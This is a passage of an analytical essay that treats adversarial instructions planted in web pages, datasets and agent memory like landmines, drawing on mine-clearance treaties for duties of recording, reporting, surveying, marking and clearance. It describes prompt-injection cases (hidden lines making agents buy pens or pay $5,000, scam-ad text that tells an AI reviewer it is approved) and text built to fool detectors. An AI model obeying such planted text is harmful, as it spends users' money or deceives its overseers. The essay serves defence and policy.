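Deleting a line from a website rarely involves such risks, so there is seldom a good reason to leave an adversarial instruction in place. The written record would still be useful, since the next owner could see what the last one found and decided. Clearing one copy may not be enough. A computer cleaned of Conficker can catch the worm again almost immediately from an infected computer on the same network, or later from a visiting contractor's laptop. A deleted instruction can similarly return to a website through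 an old template, a backup or a contractor who still has the password.

### Domains, datasets and agents

When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can usually buy it after a grace period for renewal. The buyer gets the name but none of the old files, so there is nothing to clear at first. But some people buy expired names for their existing links and search rankings, and rebuild the old pages from archived copies. If one of these pages contains an adversarial instruction, the buyer has republished it and should have the same duties as whoever planted it.

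The new owner may also receive messages from strangers' agents if instructions elsewhere still direct them to an address under the name. The owner should delete these messages and reply with at most an error notice, because replying with new instructions would make the owner a planter too.

The previous owner could have prevented this by renewing the name, which in many cases costs only a few dollars a year.

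A team that inherits a dataset has a different problem, because the original pages may be gone and researchers may need an accurate copy of what they contained. Its most urgent duty is to preserve any warnings. A warning in a separate file is easy to lose in a move, so any list the previous team kept of records with suspicious text has to move with the data. Article 5 similarly requires armies to protect minefield signs from removal or concealment. If there is no list, the new team should search the data before letting agents use it.

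Taking over an agent with stored memory is more urgent, since the agent may act on the first day. A planted note in its memory may affect it only in certain situations, so the operator can't rule one out by seeing the agent behave normally. The quickest protection, equivalent to fencing a newly captured minefield, is to withdraw the agent's power to spend money, send messages or change files until someone has reviewed its notes.

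The operator could also start the agent with an empty memory, but this would erase its useful knowledge of customers and suppliers. Carhart and Hoff's reasons for leaving a worm alone mostly don't apply here, because an office can usually manage without a purchasing agent for an afternoon, whereas a refinery can't switch off a control system so easily.

### One sale from start to finish

Suppose the supplier with the line about blue pens sells its website, customer list and inventory to a competitor in January 2027. The supplier's company continues to exist, so there will still be someone to sue. If the competitor had instead bought all the company's shares, the old liabilities would have come with the company.

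A marketing contractor wrote the line without the supplier's knowledge, so if the competitor asks only whether the supplier has planted any instructions, the supplier can truthfully say no. Better questions are who has been able to edit the site, what outside software it uses, and whether customers have complained about strange orders. Asked these, the supplier names the contractor and mentions that three customers returned blue pens they said they had never ordered.

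The returned pens give the buyer something to search for. The competitor reads the full source of the published pages, including the parts that browsers don't display, and finds the line on the price list. It then checks archived copies, much as a Bavarian landowner checks wartime photographs, and sees that the line appeared the month the contractor redesigned the site. The supplier deletes the line before the sale.

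The contract records what the supplier disclosed and makes the competitor responsible for the text from the day of the sale. The supplier agrees to answer questions for two years, and both sides make sure the contractor's password no longer works.

But the competitor hasn't checked the template for the Christmas catalogue, which is offline in January. When it publishes the catalogue the following December, the same line is still in it, and a firm's agent orders a $10 box of pens.

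The competitor should refund the $10 in any case, because it received the money. It should also delete the line at once and search every other template. The firm spent another $40 of staff time on the mistake. The competitor should probably pay for that too, because it published the catalogue itself after it had found the same line elsewhere and had 11 months to look for more.

The answer would be different if the line had been on an old page and disguised so that a careful search could not have caught it. The competitor would then owe the refund and the deletion, but the firm should bear the cost of its staff time, since it chose to let an agent spend money without approval. If the supplier had hidden the complaints about pens, the competitor could try to recover its losses from the supplier. The contractor will not pay anyone because it has gone out of business.

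According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, if an undiscovered bomb explodes, most claims under German law against the landowner or the authorities require a breach of duty and some fault, such as failing to carry out a legally required search or doing it carelessly. An owner can have to clear a bomb without being at fault, yet not owe damages if one explodes that nobody could reasonably have found.

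### Whether liability would scare buyers away

In the United States, fear of liability under the 1980 law discouraged people from buying old industrial land, including some that was only lightly polluted. This was one reason for the 2002 protection. Similar liability for websites could discourage people from taking over neglected ones.

Suppose that a buyer had to pay for all the harm from inherited instructions, however carefully the buyer had checked. Someone who goes by averages would still buy if

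$$v - p - k > q \times H$$

where $v$ is what the site is worth to the buyer, $p$ the price, $k$ the cost of checking, $q$ the chance that the check misses an instruction, and $H$ the expected harm before someone finds it.

Take an old recipe site worth $2,000 to the buyer, with a price of $1,200 and a checking cost of $300. That leaves $500. Now suppose the site might contain the comment from the earlier example that asks agents for $5,000 and causes an average of $60 of harm a day. Over a year that is $21,900, so liability would put the buyer off only if the chance of missing such a comment were above

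$$\frac{500}{21{,}900} \approx 2.3\%$$

The real chance is almost certainly much lower. The search of Common Crawl found instructions of any kind on one host in 87,000, and hardly any asked for money. Even if the search missed 99 out of every 100 hosts with instructions, and every instruction were as bad as this one, the chance before any check would be about 0.1% and the expected bill about $25.

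Small buyers may not decide by average cost, however. A single bill of $21,900 is more than ten times what the recipe site is worth, and the buyer might not be able to afford it. Limiting liability to the value of the site, as German courts usually do with land, would cap it at $2,000. Buyers who had properly checked the site could be exempt from damages, which would give them a reason to check.

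Deterring buyers also matters less for websites than for land. A polluted factory site stays polluted if nobody buys it, whereas a neglected website that nobody buys eventually goes offline when its hosting bill goes unpaid, which removes the instruction from that address.

Free code repositories and public datasets are an exception, because they can stay online for years with nobody funding or maintaining them. The people who take them over are often volunteers, so even an expected bill of $25 could deter them, leaving the old text online with nobody looking for it. Whoever takes over should have to search for adversarial instructions and deal with any they find, but shouldn't have to pay for harm from text they missed.

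## Recording and reporting

Anyone who takes over a contaminated area can clear it much faster with a list of what is there. The party that used the weapons is the best source of that list, so two of the treaties require it to record what it used and pass the record on.

### What the treaties require

Article 9 of the United Nations' Amended Protocol II requires each side to record its mines and booby-traps as the protocol's Technical Annex sets out, so the annex is binding. A minefield record must fix the position from at least two reference points and show the perimeter. It must also give the type and number of mines, how and when soldiers laid them, their fuses, and any device that sets them off if someone tampers with them. The record for each booby-trap must give its precise location and operating mechanism.

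When active hostilities end, each side must use its records without delay to protect civilians in areas it controls. It must also give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records of whatever it laid in areas it no longer controls.

The United Nations' Protocol V is less strict. Article 4 requires states to record their use of munitions "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable", and to share the information with the party that controls the ground. Former enemies who won't speak to each other can send it through a third party such as the UN. The duty to record and share is binding, but the list of what to record is in an annex that states follow voluntarily. GICHD notes that there is no internationally agreed format.

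Part 1 of that annex suggests recording which areas an army targeted, the types and approximate numbers of munitions it used there, and where the unexploded ones probably are. The state should release this record as soon as possible, including to organisations that clear the ground or warn civilians, and should add how to recognise the munitions and dispose of them safely.

Both protocols allow a state to withhold information for security reasons. Amended Protocol II limits this to the period when one side's forces are on the other's territory, and then requires disclosure as soon as security permits. Protocol V makes the duty to share information subject to a state's "legitimate security interests" and sets no time limit on withholding.

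That difference would matter for a website. A tester can reasonably keep a planted instruction secret from the staff whose agent is under test, but only until the test ends. A site owner who hides bait for scrapers wants it kept secret for as long as it is in use, possibly forever, so Protocol V's wording might never require that owner to tell anybody. The stricter rule is the better model because most planted instructions resemble traps and recording each one takes a few minutes.

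### Strike data in Lebanon

The UN estimated that Israel dropped about four million bomblets on south Lebanon in the last three days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and that about a million failed to explode. IRIN's *Deminers find new cluster bomb sites without Israeli data* (2008) reports that the UN centre coordinating clearance knew of 796 contaminated sites at the end of October 2006 and 961 by late December 2007. The centre postponed its target for clearing most of the bomblets by a year, to the end of 2008, and its spokeswoman called the lack of Israeli strike data the biggest obstacle.

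Israel had handed over some maps. According to Human Rights Watch's *Clearance and Risk Awareness*, these had circles around areas that might contain unexploded munitions but did not distinguish cluster bombs from other weapons. The UN centre called them "absolutely useless" and asked for the date, position and weapon of each strike.

The Israeli army had more precise records. A rocket platoon commander told Human Rights Watch that the launchers' computers and handwritten logs held the firing coordinates. A reserve officer told a reporter, "We are talking about one huge email." An army lawyer said the army had given the best information it could within operational and military restrictions. In May 2009, nearly three years after the war, the UN force in Lebanon confirmed that it had received the strike data, according to UN News' *Israel hands over cluster bomb maps to UN force in Lebanon*.

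The missing data can explain only part of the delay, because the number of bomblets was also exceptional. But 17 months after the war, teams were still discovering about ten sites a month, and with a list of strikes they would have known where to look. Protocol V was not yet in force during the war, and Israel had not ratified it.

### The dispute over minefield maps

Unlike in Lebanon, where Israel withheld records, good records may never have existed in the dispute between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The two countries fought over Nagorno-Karabakh from 1988 to 1994 and again in 2020, and Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in September 2023. Both sides had laid mines along a front about 254 km long. Neither country is a party to Amended Protocol II, so Article 9 doesn't bind them.

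Armenia's foreign ministry says it gave Azerbaijan 972 minefield records "without preconditions" between June and November 2021 (Armenpress, *Armenia ready to verify accuracy of minefield maps with int’l experts*). But Kucera reports in *Armenia and Azerbaijan exchange detainees for mine maps* that, in the first handover, Azerbaijan released 15 Armenian detainees in exchange for maps of 97,000 mines.

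In January 2024 Armenia said it would give Azerbaijan eight more minefield documents, which its security service had found by questioning former soldiers from Nagorno-Karabakh (Armenpress' *Armenia to provide new minefield maps to Azerbaijani side in coming days*). The ministry insists no better maps exist. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), an independent survey, reports that officials from both Armenia and the former Nagorno-Karabakh have said accurate maps don't exist.

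Azerbaijan's demining agency, ANAMA, says the records are only 25% accurate. In Vesti.az's *ANAMA*, the agency's head says the coordinates of the reference points are wrong and the records don't match the real minefields. Azernews' *Missing minefield maps* (2026), a strongly pro-Azerbaijani account, adds that Armenia has provided no records for the longer front of about 480 km that existed between 2020 and 2023.

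The 25% may partly measure how many mines the maps omit, rather than how accurately they place the ones they show. Mine Action Review counts 390,494 mines in the records. Azerbaijan's foreign ministry puts the true number closer to 1.5 million, according to JAMnews' *'Azerbaijan wants to derail peace process'*, which would make the recorded mines 26% of the total. Armenia replies that Azerbaijan laid most of the mines itself in the early years of the conflict, which Azerbaijan denies. If Armenia is right, it could not have maps of most of the mines.

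Azerbaijan's own clearance results don't settle the total. From November 2020 to November 2026 its teams cleared 3,122 km² and found 69,316 mines, on Azernews' figures. At the end of 2020 Azerbaijan had estimated the contaminated area at 11,677 km², according to Mine Action Review's 2026 report. If the whole area had as many mines per square kilometre as the cleared part, the total would be

$$69{,}316 \times \frac{11{,}677}{3{,}122} \approx 259{,}000$$

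This is fewer than the Armenian records alone list. The figure of 1.5 million would be right only if the remaining land had about seven and a half times as many mines per square kilometre as the land already cleared. That is possible, because armies lay mines in dense belts, but it is a large assumption.

After the 2020 war, Azerbaijan classified land as high, medium or low threat, but it has since stopped doing so because it has no reliable maps. At the end of 2025, about 8,550 of the 9,201 km² it had recorded were only suspected of contamination. Its teams may therefore spend months on uncontaminated land.

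Better maps would solve only part of the problem. The 2021 records cover the former front, but 167 of the 279 mine incidents that ANAMA recorded over the six years happened away from it. Azerbaijan also doesn't allow its teams to take suspected land off the list using evidence gathered without entering the land. Mine Action Review recommends changing this rule, which Azerbaijan could do without Armenia's help.

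Armenia has offered to let international experts check the maps and has given copies of the 2024 maps to unnamed international partners (Armenpress' *Armenia's minefield maps, transferred to Azerbaijan, provided to some international partners* (2024)). Robert Ghevondyan, an analyst who spoke to JAMnews, doubts that Azerbaijan would agree, because it avoids any international presence in the region. Checking even a few dozen maps on the ground would show whether 25% is a fair figure.

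### A record for a planted instruction

Armenia tried to reconstruct records from soldiers' memories, and its experience is a good reason to write records at the time. A company that asks its former contractors in 2030 what instructions they hid on its website will probably have no more success.

The hypothetical office supplier hires a security tester in November 2026 to find out whether its customer-service agent obeys text in reviews and documents. With the supplier's permission, the tester plants three instructions. The completed record below takes its fields from the two annexes and omits the wording of the planted instructions.

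| Field | Source | Completed entry |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Both | Stapler page, third review; desk-lamp page, first review; PDF price list, foot of page 4 |
| Number | Both | Three |
| Type | Both | Asks an AI agent to put the word "marmalade" in its answer. Involves no payments, deletions or private data |
| Date laid and lifetime | Amended Protocol II | 9 November 2026, 10:00. Removal due 20 November, 17:00 |
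| Method of laying | Amended Protocol II | Reviews: test customer account. Price list: the site's own editing software |
| Trigger | Amended Protocol II | Any agent that reads the text; no date or password needed |
| Obstacles to removal | Amended Protocol II (anti-handling devices) | The site rebuilds the price list from a template every Monday, so a correction to the PDF alone will not last |
| How to recognise it | Protocol V | One English sentence of 31 words, ending in the test number T-0417. The tester holds a fingerprint of the exact wording |
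| Known and probable remnants | Protocol V | Reviews deleted and template corrected on 20 November. 14 customers had downloaded the old price list, and a web archive had saved the stapler page |
| Safe disposal | Protocol V | Delete by hand, not by asking an AI agent to do it. Correct the template before the PDF. Check the agent's stored notes for "marmalade" |
| Recipients and timing | Protocol V | Supplier's web manager: full record before the test. The 14 customers and the archive: notice on 20 November |

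The entry on remnants will usually be the hardest to complete and the most useful, because the tester knows where the text started but not where it went. GICHD warns of a similar problem with munitions, where an army's records show where it aimed, a later survey finds the munitions at different coordinates, and the database lists one hazard twice. Giving each planted instruction a number, and listing its copies under that number, would avoid such duplicate entries.

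The record of a copy in a large archive should locate it as precisely as the archive's own catalogue does. Common Crawl, for example, gives each collection an identifier and divides it into files, which Khodayari and colleagues searched using 50 parallel programs. A record that names the collection and the file would let the maintainers go straight to the copy.

Amended Protocol II requires armies to keep copies of their records at a level of command high enough to protect them. The supplier should likewise hold its own copy, since the tester may change jobs or go out of business.

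### Where to report an instruction

Someone who finds an instruction they didn't plant should first report it to the site's owner. Some sites have a standard file, security.txt, that lists a contact for security problems. Most larger reporting systems serve other purposes.

The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers flaws in products. In 2025 it added a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that let a malicious email make the assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. Emails and web pages that exploit such flaws don't get their own entries. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also focuses on flaws in products. From September 2026, it requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.

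The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. A case in which an agent sent $5,000 to a stranger would qualify, but a page with planted instructions that no agent has yet obeyed probably wouldn't. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also covers "hazards", circumstances in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm. A planted instruction might fit that definition, but the monitor draws its cases from news stories, and newspapers are unlikely to report a comment on a recipe site.

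The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a similar duty. An agent that buys an unwanted box of pens falls far below this threshold, and buying office supplies isn't a high-risk use. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so a line hidden in a CV could contribute to a reportable incident if the software then discriminated unlawfully. Even then, the provider would report what its system did, and whoever controls the text would have no duty to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as screening applicants to as late as December 2027.

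Systems for reporting harmful websites come closer to what is needed for planted instructions, because they treat the page itself as the hazard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lets the public report suspicious websites and can ask a hosting company to take one down. Google's Safe Browsing service accepts reports of phishing and malware pages, and browsers that use it warn people before they open those pages.

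But both services were developed to protect people. The request for $5,000 from agents looks enough like an ordinary scam to fit, but the line about pens doesn't. An agent that fetches pages without a normal browser may also never receive the browser's warning. Expanding these services to accept reports of planted instructions and to send warnings to agents would probably achieve more than setting up a new agency.

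### The danger of a public register

Unlike a map of a minefield, a list of planted instructions that includes their wording reproduces the hazard. This already happens on a small scale. Help Net Security's article about traps for AI agents uses a stock phrase from such attacks as a subheading, so an agent that reads the article also reads the phrase. That phrase is harmless by itself, but a public register would contain thousands of complete instructions.

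Suppose an agent has a 0.6% chance of following any one instruction, the rate for closed models in the summarising trials. If the chances were independent, the probability that it followed at least one from a page of 100 would be

$$1 - 0.994^{100} \approx 45\%$$

The real figure would probably be much lower, because a model that resists one instruction tends to resist similar ones, and a heading that labels them as attacks should help. But it is still bad to leave a page of attack text where agents will find it.

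For most instructions, the risk that publishing the text will help attackers is a smaller worry, because the common wordings are already public and an attacker can write another in a minute. But if an instruction reliably defeats a current model, a register shouldn't publish its wording until it stops working.

One solution is to show the full text only to those who run the affected sites, archives and agents. There is a precedent in Amended Protocol II, under which a peacekeeping or relief mission that a state tells in confidence where mines are may not pass the information on without permission. But any small business can now run an agent, and the people running a register can't vet them all. GICHD also recommends a single master database open to all interested parties so that everyone works from the same information, which restricted access would partly prevent.

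Fingerprints, or hashes, solve more of the problem. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can turn the code back into the text. Safe Browsing already uses roughly this method for web addresses. The browser stores shortened fingerprints of dangerous addresses and requests the full ones from Google only when it finds a possible match. An agent's software could check the pages it fetches in the same way and remove a planted line before it reaches the model.

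Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint, so an exact match misses altered copies. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would catch more variants, but would also flag more tutorials and news stories. Anyone can also calculate the fingerprint of a well-known phrase and check whether it is in the register, but this reveals little because the phrase is already well known.

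Delaying publication gives the site's owner time to remove the text, just as security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw. But agents keep reading the page during the delay, so the register should issue the fingerprint immediately and delay only the wording. It also needs a fixed deadline for telling the people who must clear the text, or they could wait as long as the teams in Lebanon did.

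The public entry for the supplier's test could consist of the test number, the fingerprint, the dates and a note that the originals are gone. The 14 customers who downloaded the price list should get the full record, including the word "marmalade", because their agents may already have stored the instruction in a form that no longer matches the fingerprint.

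## Finding and marking

Anyone who has to clear a place without a record of what is there must search it. Searching land is slow and dangerous, so deminers try not to search ground that probably contains nothing. The UN-backed International Mine Action Standards describe how to avoid such searches. The United Nations' Protocol V requires states to take these standards into account when they survey, mark and clear.

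### How deminers survey suspected land

Surveyors first study military records, maps and accident reports. In the non-technical survey that follows, a team interviews residents and former soldiers and looks at the land from a safe place. A technical survey team enters the ground only after that, using detectors, dogs or machines to find out whether explosives are there and how far they extend, and full clearance follows.

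Each stage costs more than the last. Slides from GICHD (2013) show the stages as a pyramid, with one dollar sign for desk work and four for clearance. Sri Lanka's national standard, *SLNMAS 04.10* (SLNMAC, 2024), puts non-technical survey before any physical work because the survey is cheap and makes the later stages more efficient.

GICHD's advisory technical note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) explains how evidence determines what happens next. Indirect evidence makes an area "suspected", and direct evidence makes it "confirmed". These standards don't cover websites, so the last column below is only a suggestion.

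| Class of area | Evidence on land | Possible equivalent on a website |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | A resident or former soldier reports explosives | A customer complains about strange orders |
| Suspected | An accident at an unknown spot | An agent misbehaves after reading several sites |
| Confirmed | A visible mine or crater | Someone has read the planted text in its context |
| Confirmed | An animal sets off a mine | A test agent follows the instruction |

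Surveyors can also take land off the list without going onto the land. One of the note's sample criteria is that farmers have worked the land to a depth of 10 cm for three years, and that two informants besides the landowner confirm this. Ploughing for that long would probably reveal any mine there.

This method works badly for web pages, because years of uneventful visits are weak evidence that a page is safe. If an instruction works on 0.6% of the agents that read it, there is a 30% chance that 200 agents in a row will read it without incident ($0.994^{200} \approx 0.30$). Next year's agents may also be easier to fool than this year's.

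Surveys have often overstated how much land contains explosives. GICHD's 2008 handbook reports that some surveys based on local opinion listed many areas that had none, and that the inflated totals discouraged donors. GICHD (2011) still found that too much land went through full clearance when a cheaper survey could have released it. The 2021 note warns against drawing a large confirmed area around a single visible mine. Similarly, one planted comment on a large website is no reason to treat every page as dangerous.

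### Searching the web in stages

Khodayari and colleagues also started with methods that need little computation and moved on to more demanding ones. They collected phrases from published attacks and research, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963. The Aho–Corasick algorithm searches for all the phrases in a single pass through the text, so a long list adds little computation. They had considered machine-learning detectors but judged that these would need too much computation for more than a billion pages.

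The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. The researchers saved the 1,000 characters around each match and grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what harmless matches look like, and gave similar matches the same label. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, giving priority to hidden text, then read the remaining matches individually. They counted a match as real if it worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not if it only quoted or explained one.

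Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43%) were real. Counted by website, the success rate was lower, with real instructions on 285 of 999 hosts.

Even 43% makes the phrases look more accurate than they were, because the researchers accepted all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers without this scrutiny. Without the headers, the share is

$$\frac{12{,}075 - 5{,}408}{27{,}860 - 5{,}408} = \frac{6{,}667}{22{,}452} \approx 30\%$$

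About seven in ten matches in the pages themselves were false alarms. That is tolerable, because there were only 15,785 of them in 1.2 billion pages, or one per 76,000 pages, and two people could sort through them.

### What a phrase search misses

A more serious weakness is that the search misses commands that don't match its exact phrase, such as the same command in Portuguese. The scam advertisement found by Unit 42 disguised some of its commands with invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. A language model may still understand these commands, but a search for the exact phrase won't find them. The page also used a script to assemble some of its text after a delay, so a scanner that read only the original source would have missed that text.

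To find text that a site shows only to AI agents, a surveyor could fetch each page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an AI agent, and compare the results. This doubles the work, and a careful attacker might still recognise the surveyor from its network address.

### Detectors based on machine learning

A trained detector can catch wording that isn't on any list. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a small model that checks the code and a screenshot of each page an agent visits, so it can also find text in images. It caught at least 99.6% of the attacks in the test set they built for it and every attack in four older sets.

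When an agent did ordinary web tasks with no attacks, WARD raised a false alarm at about 0.25% of the agent's steps, compared with 7% and 13% for the two versions of a rival called WebAgentGuard. False alarms can interrupt legitimate work. The worse version of WebAgentGuard reduced the agent's performance by about 8%, while WARD reduced it by less than half a percent.

For protecting one agent, 0.25% is very good, but for surveying the web it is hopeless. Across 1.2 billion pages it would produce

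$$0.0025 \times 1{,}200{,}000{,}000 = 3{,}000{,}000$$

false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found real instructions on 9,676 pages in that data, so there would be about 310 false alarms for every page they know to be contaminated. The rate for crawled pages may differ from the rate for an agent's steps, but it would have to be about 190 times lower to match the phrase search.

The usual test scores don't show this problem. Half of the pages in the WARD test set were attacks, and about 99% of the detector's alarms were correct. On the open web, where perhaps one page in 100,000 contains an adversarial instruction, well under 1% of its alarms would be correct.

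A trained detector could still measure how much the phrase search misses. It would raise about 2,500 false alarms on a million random pages, far fewer than the matches Khodayari and colleagues sorted. At the rate they measured with the phrase search, about eight of those million pages should contain an instruction. If reviewers confirmed 40 instead, the phrase search probably missed about four-fifths of the instructions.

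### Signs for people

Deleting an adversarial instruction is usually easier than marking it. But web archivists want to preserve pages as they were, and security researchers need examples of attacks, so some of these instructions will stay where agents can read them, and somebody should mark them.

Part 2 of Protocol V's voluntary Technical Annex recommends warning signs in a form that the local community recognises. As far as possible, they should be visible, legible, durable and resistant to the environment, and should show which side of the boundary is dangerous. LMAC's *Marking of Explosive Ordnance Hazards* (2023), Lebanon's national standard, makes the last point mandatory by requiring marks to "unambiguously differentiate between safe and hazardous areas".

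GICHD's 2008 handbook summarises the more detailed rules in the international standards of the time. Signs had to face outwards and be visible in daylight from 30 metres. Their materials had to be nearly worthless, because people take anything useful. The rules also banned signs made from old munition casings, which makes sense because a warning sign shouldn't look like a munition.

The current edition puts more emphasis on whether marks work. Hartley, Pechera and Logie (2023), in *IMAS*, explain that the previous edition focused on the type of sign or barrier, and that the new one also covers long-term monitoring and maintenance, which had been a problem in several countries.

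A clear sign can still fail if people have a strong reason to ignore it. GICHD describes a village in Kabul province where there had been more than 30 casualties in one contaminated area full of fruit trees. Young villagers went past the warning signs to collect walnuts, cherries and firewood. In Croatia there had been no incidents inside fenced areas, but GICHD doesn't think fences generally stop people who are determined to get in.

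### Signs for machines

A sign at the edge of a minefield lets people stop before they enter. A language model that receives a warning in the same text as an adversarial instruction has already been exposed to the instruction. To count as visible, a mark must therefore reach the agent's ordinary software before the planted text reaches the model. For example, an archive could put the mark in its own record of a saved page and leave the page itself unchanged.

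The other marking requirements also have equivalents for planted text. A legible mark has a fixed format that software can recognise without interpreting it. A durable mark stays with the text when someone copies it. To show which side is safe, the mark has to identify where the planted text begins and ends, so that software can remove that passage and pass on the rest.

Unit 42 began its 2026 article on planted instructions with another kind of warning. It first recommends that people not use an AI agent to read the page. It then gives a "directive for AI agents" telling any agent that reads the page anyway to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes, extract text from the images or open the malicious links it lists.

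An agent that starts at the top of the article can easily find the notice. But many systems split pages into passages and retrieve only those that seem relevant, so an agent may receive an example from the middle of the article without the notice. Copying that example elsewhere also separates it from the notice.

The notice is itself an instruction in a web page, and developers try to train agents not to obey such instructions. An agent that obeys them anyway may follow the notice and then one of the attacks below it, and one that ignores them doesn't need the notice. The notice probably helps most with agents in between, which can treat it as information about the article. A researcher could measure its effect by giving the same agents the article with and without it.

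### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique code that researchers put in a file so that AI developers can recognise the file and leave it out of training. It is meant to be read by the developer's software, not by the model. Test makers use canary strings because a model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models from 2022. Other test makers later included the BIG-bench code in their own strings, so that a developer who filtered for that code would catch their files too.

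Developers have not reliably filtered out text that contains the string. According to the same post, GPT-4, Claude Opus 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce it, and *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini did so reliably. A model is very unlikely to produce a code this long by chance, so some text containing it must have been in the training data.

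That text may not have been the test itself, because people also quote the string when discussing canary strings. The list of models is also one-sided, since a developer that filters out every copy leaves no evidence to notice. The five models do show that nobody can count on the mark to keep a file out of training.

Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches for the contents of the tests instead of the string, and *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports the same. A commenter under the canary post argues that this filter is stronger because it catches a copied test question even if somebody has removed the string. But it can miss related material, such as a discussion of a test that doesn't quote its questions. Both forum posts on Google's choice favour using the two filters together, and this seems right, since searching for one more fixed string adds almost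 no work.

Anthropic's case is harder to explain. According to the canary post, the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters for canary strings, yet Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced one. The post doesn't suggest how the string got through.

A big advantage of canary strings over Unit 42's notice is that outsiders can check whether developers honour them, by asking a finished model for the string. An archive could put a similar code on its copies of pages with planted instructions, so that developers could keep those copies out of training and an agent's software could block them. But a canary string marks a whole file, so if a 40-page document contains one planted sentence, a filter that relies on the string will discard all 40 pages.

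### False marks

Anyone who can write on a page can also write a false mark. On land, this would be like letting the army that laid the mines put up the signs marking the path as safe. In a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 found, the hidden text included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and it repeated the word "approved" several times.

An agent should therefore never accept a page's own assurance that it is safe. A useful safe mark has to come separately, from someone the agent's operator has chosen to trust. It should also apply only to the version that person checked, because the owner could change the page later.

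False warnings do less damage to the agent, but they can hurt the site. The attacks Unit 42 describes include pages that trigger a model's safety filters so that it refuses to read them. A site owner may use this to keep AI systems out. A competitor could also post a fake warning in the hypothetical office supplier's product reviews, and agents would then buy paper elsewhere.

Amended Protocol II uses the term "phoney minefield" for an area without mines that is made to look mined. Armies may create phoney minefields but must record them, because the protocol counts them as minefields. A similar rule would let a site owner post a false warning about adversarial instructions on their own pages if they kept a record of it, but would not let a competitor post one there.

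The buyer and the supplier have different interests here. Suppose that ignoring a true warning exposes the buyer to a 0.6% chance of losing $5,000, an average loss of $30, and that skipping the page means missing a saving of $2. If $q$ is the share of warnings that are true, the buyer should skip the page when

$$30q > 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{1}{15}$$

So the buyer should heed the warnings even if nine in ten are false. But the supplier loses a sale each time and cannot make buyers cover that loss.

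The fairest solution is to limit each mark to the part of the page that its author controls. A reviewer could mark their own review as dangerous but not the price list above it. The website's software would have to enforce this by placing the marks itself, outside the text that reviewers can edit. An agent would then skip the marked review and still read the price list.

### Traps for the detector

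Article 3(5) of Amended Protocol II bans mines and booby-traps specifically designed to explode when someone uses an ordinary mine detector near them. These devices serve little purpose except to kill the people clearing mines.

Some planted text also targets the systems that search for it. The scam advertisement for glasses addressed the AI system that reviews advertisements, not potential buyers. Cao and colleagues tested the same approach by adding text that imitated a detector's "harmless" verdict to attack pages. On one set of fake pop-ups, the smaller version of WebAgentGuard caught 38% of the attacks without the added text and as few as 2.5% with it.

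Their own detector was vulnerable too until they trained it on 10,500 pages with text of this kind. Before the training, the larger of its two versions caught only 17% of the attacks in one test. Afterwards, both versions caught every attack, although the tests used new wording. An automated attacker that could keep revising its text in response to the defence still succeeded against about 3% of samples, compared with 92% for two older defences.

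Article 3(5) is an imperfect comparison because a mine that reacts to a detector hurts the deminer, while this text doesn't harm the deminer but hides the danger from everyone who comes later. Article 4 of the same protocol may be a better match. It bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors can't find, and the Technical Annex requires each mine to give a signal equal to that of at least 8 grams of iron.

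Together, the two articles suggest a rule that nobody may put text on the public web to mislead a scanner, or disguise an instruction so that scanners miss it. Researchers could still write such text to train detectors, as Cao and colleagues did, if they kept it away from other people's systems. Site owners who plant text against scrapers would object that a scraper could then find and remove it. Armies accepted the same disadvantage, since 8 grams of iron also makes a mine easier for the enemy to find.

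## Removing the instructions and declaring a place clear

Whoever finds an adversarial instruction has to remove it and then decide whether other people can treat the place as safe. The decision is often harder than the removal, because a search can miss other instructions. Deminers face the same problem and handle it by agreeing beforehand on what counts as finished.

### When a minefield counts as clear

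*Land Release* (2009, amended February 2019), the United Nations Mine Action Service's international standard, defines clearance as removing or destroying all explosive hazards "from a specified area to a specified depth or other agreed parameters". The national authority sets these limits. If it sets a depth of 20 cm, a field can count as cleared even if a bomb remains two metres below the surface.

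The "other agreed parameters" date from 2018. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, which covers improvised explosive devices, explains that depth alone doesn't suit towns, where one task may include several types of space. A building counts as cleared when all its structural surfaces, loose items and household fittings are free of explosives. GICHD recommends choosing parameters that fit the planned use of the place and the threat the evidence points to. A website is more like a house than a field here, since a planted instruction can sit in a header, a template or a picture.

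Within the agreed limits, deminers must make "all reasonable effort", a standard that each national authority defines in detail. They have met it when committing more resources would be unreasonable for the expected results. In practice, this means their work should have found and removed any explosives that were there. UNMAS requires the same confidence before surveyors release land without clearing it. The authority can leave an area until last because few people use it, but can't release it for that reason.

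*All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* points out that this standard doesn't reduce a state's treaty duties. A member of the Mine Ban Convention that finds another mine after finishing its programme must still destroy it.

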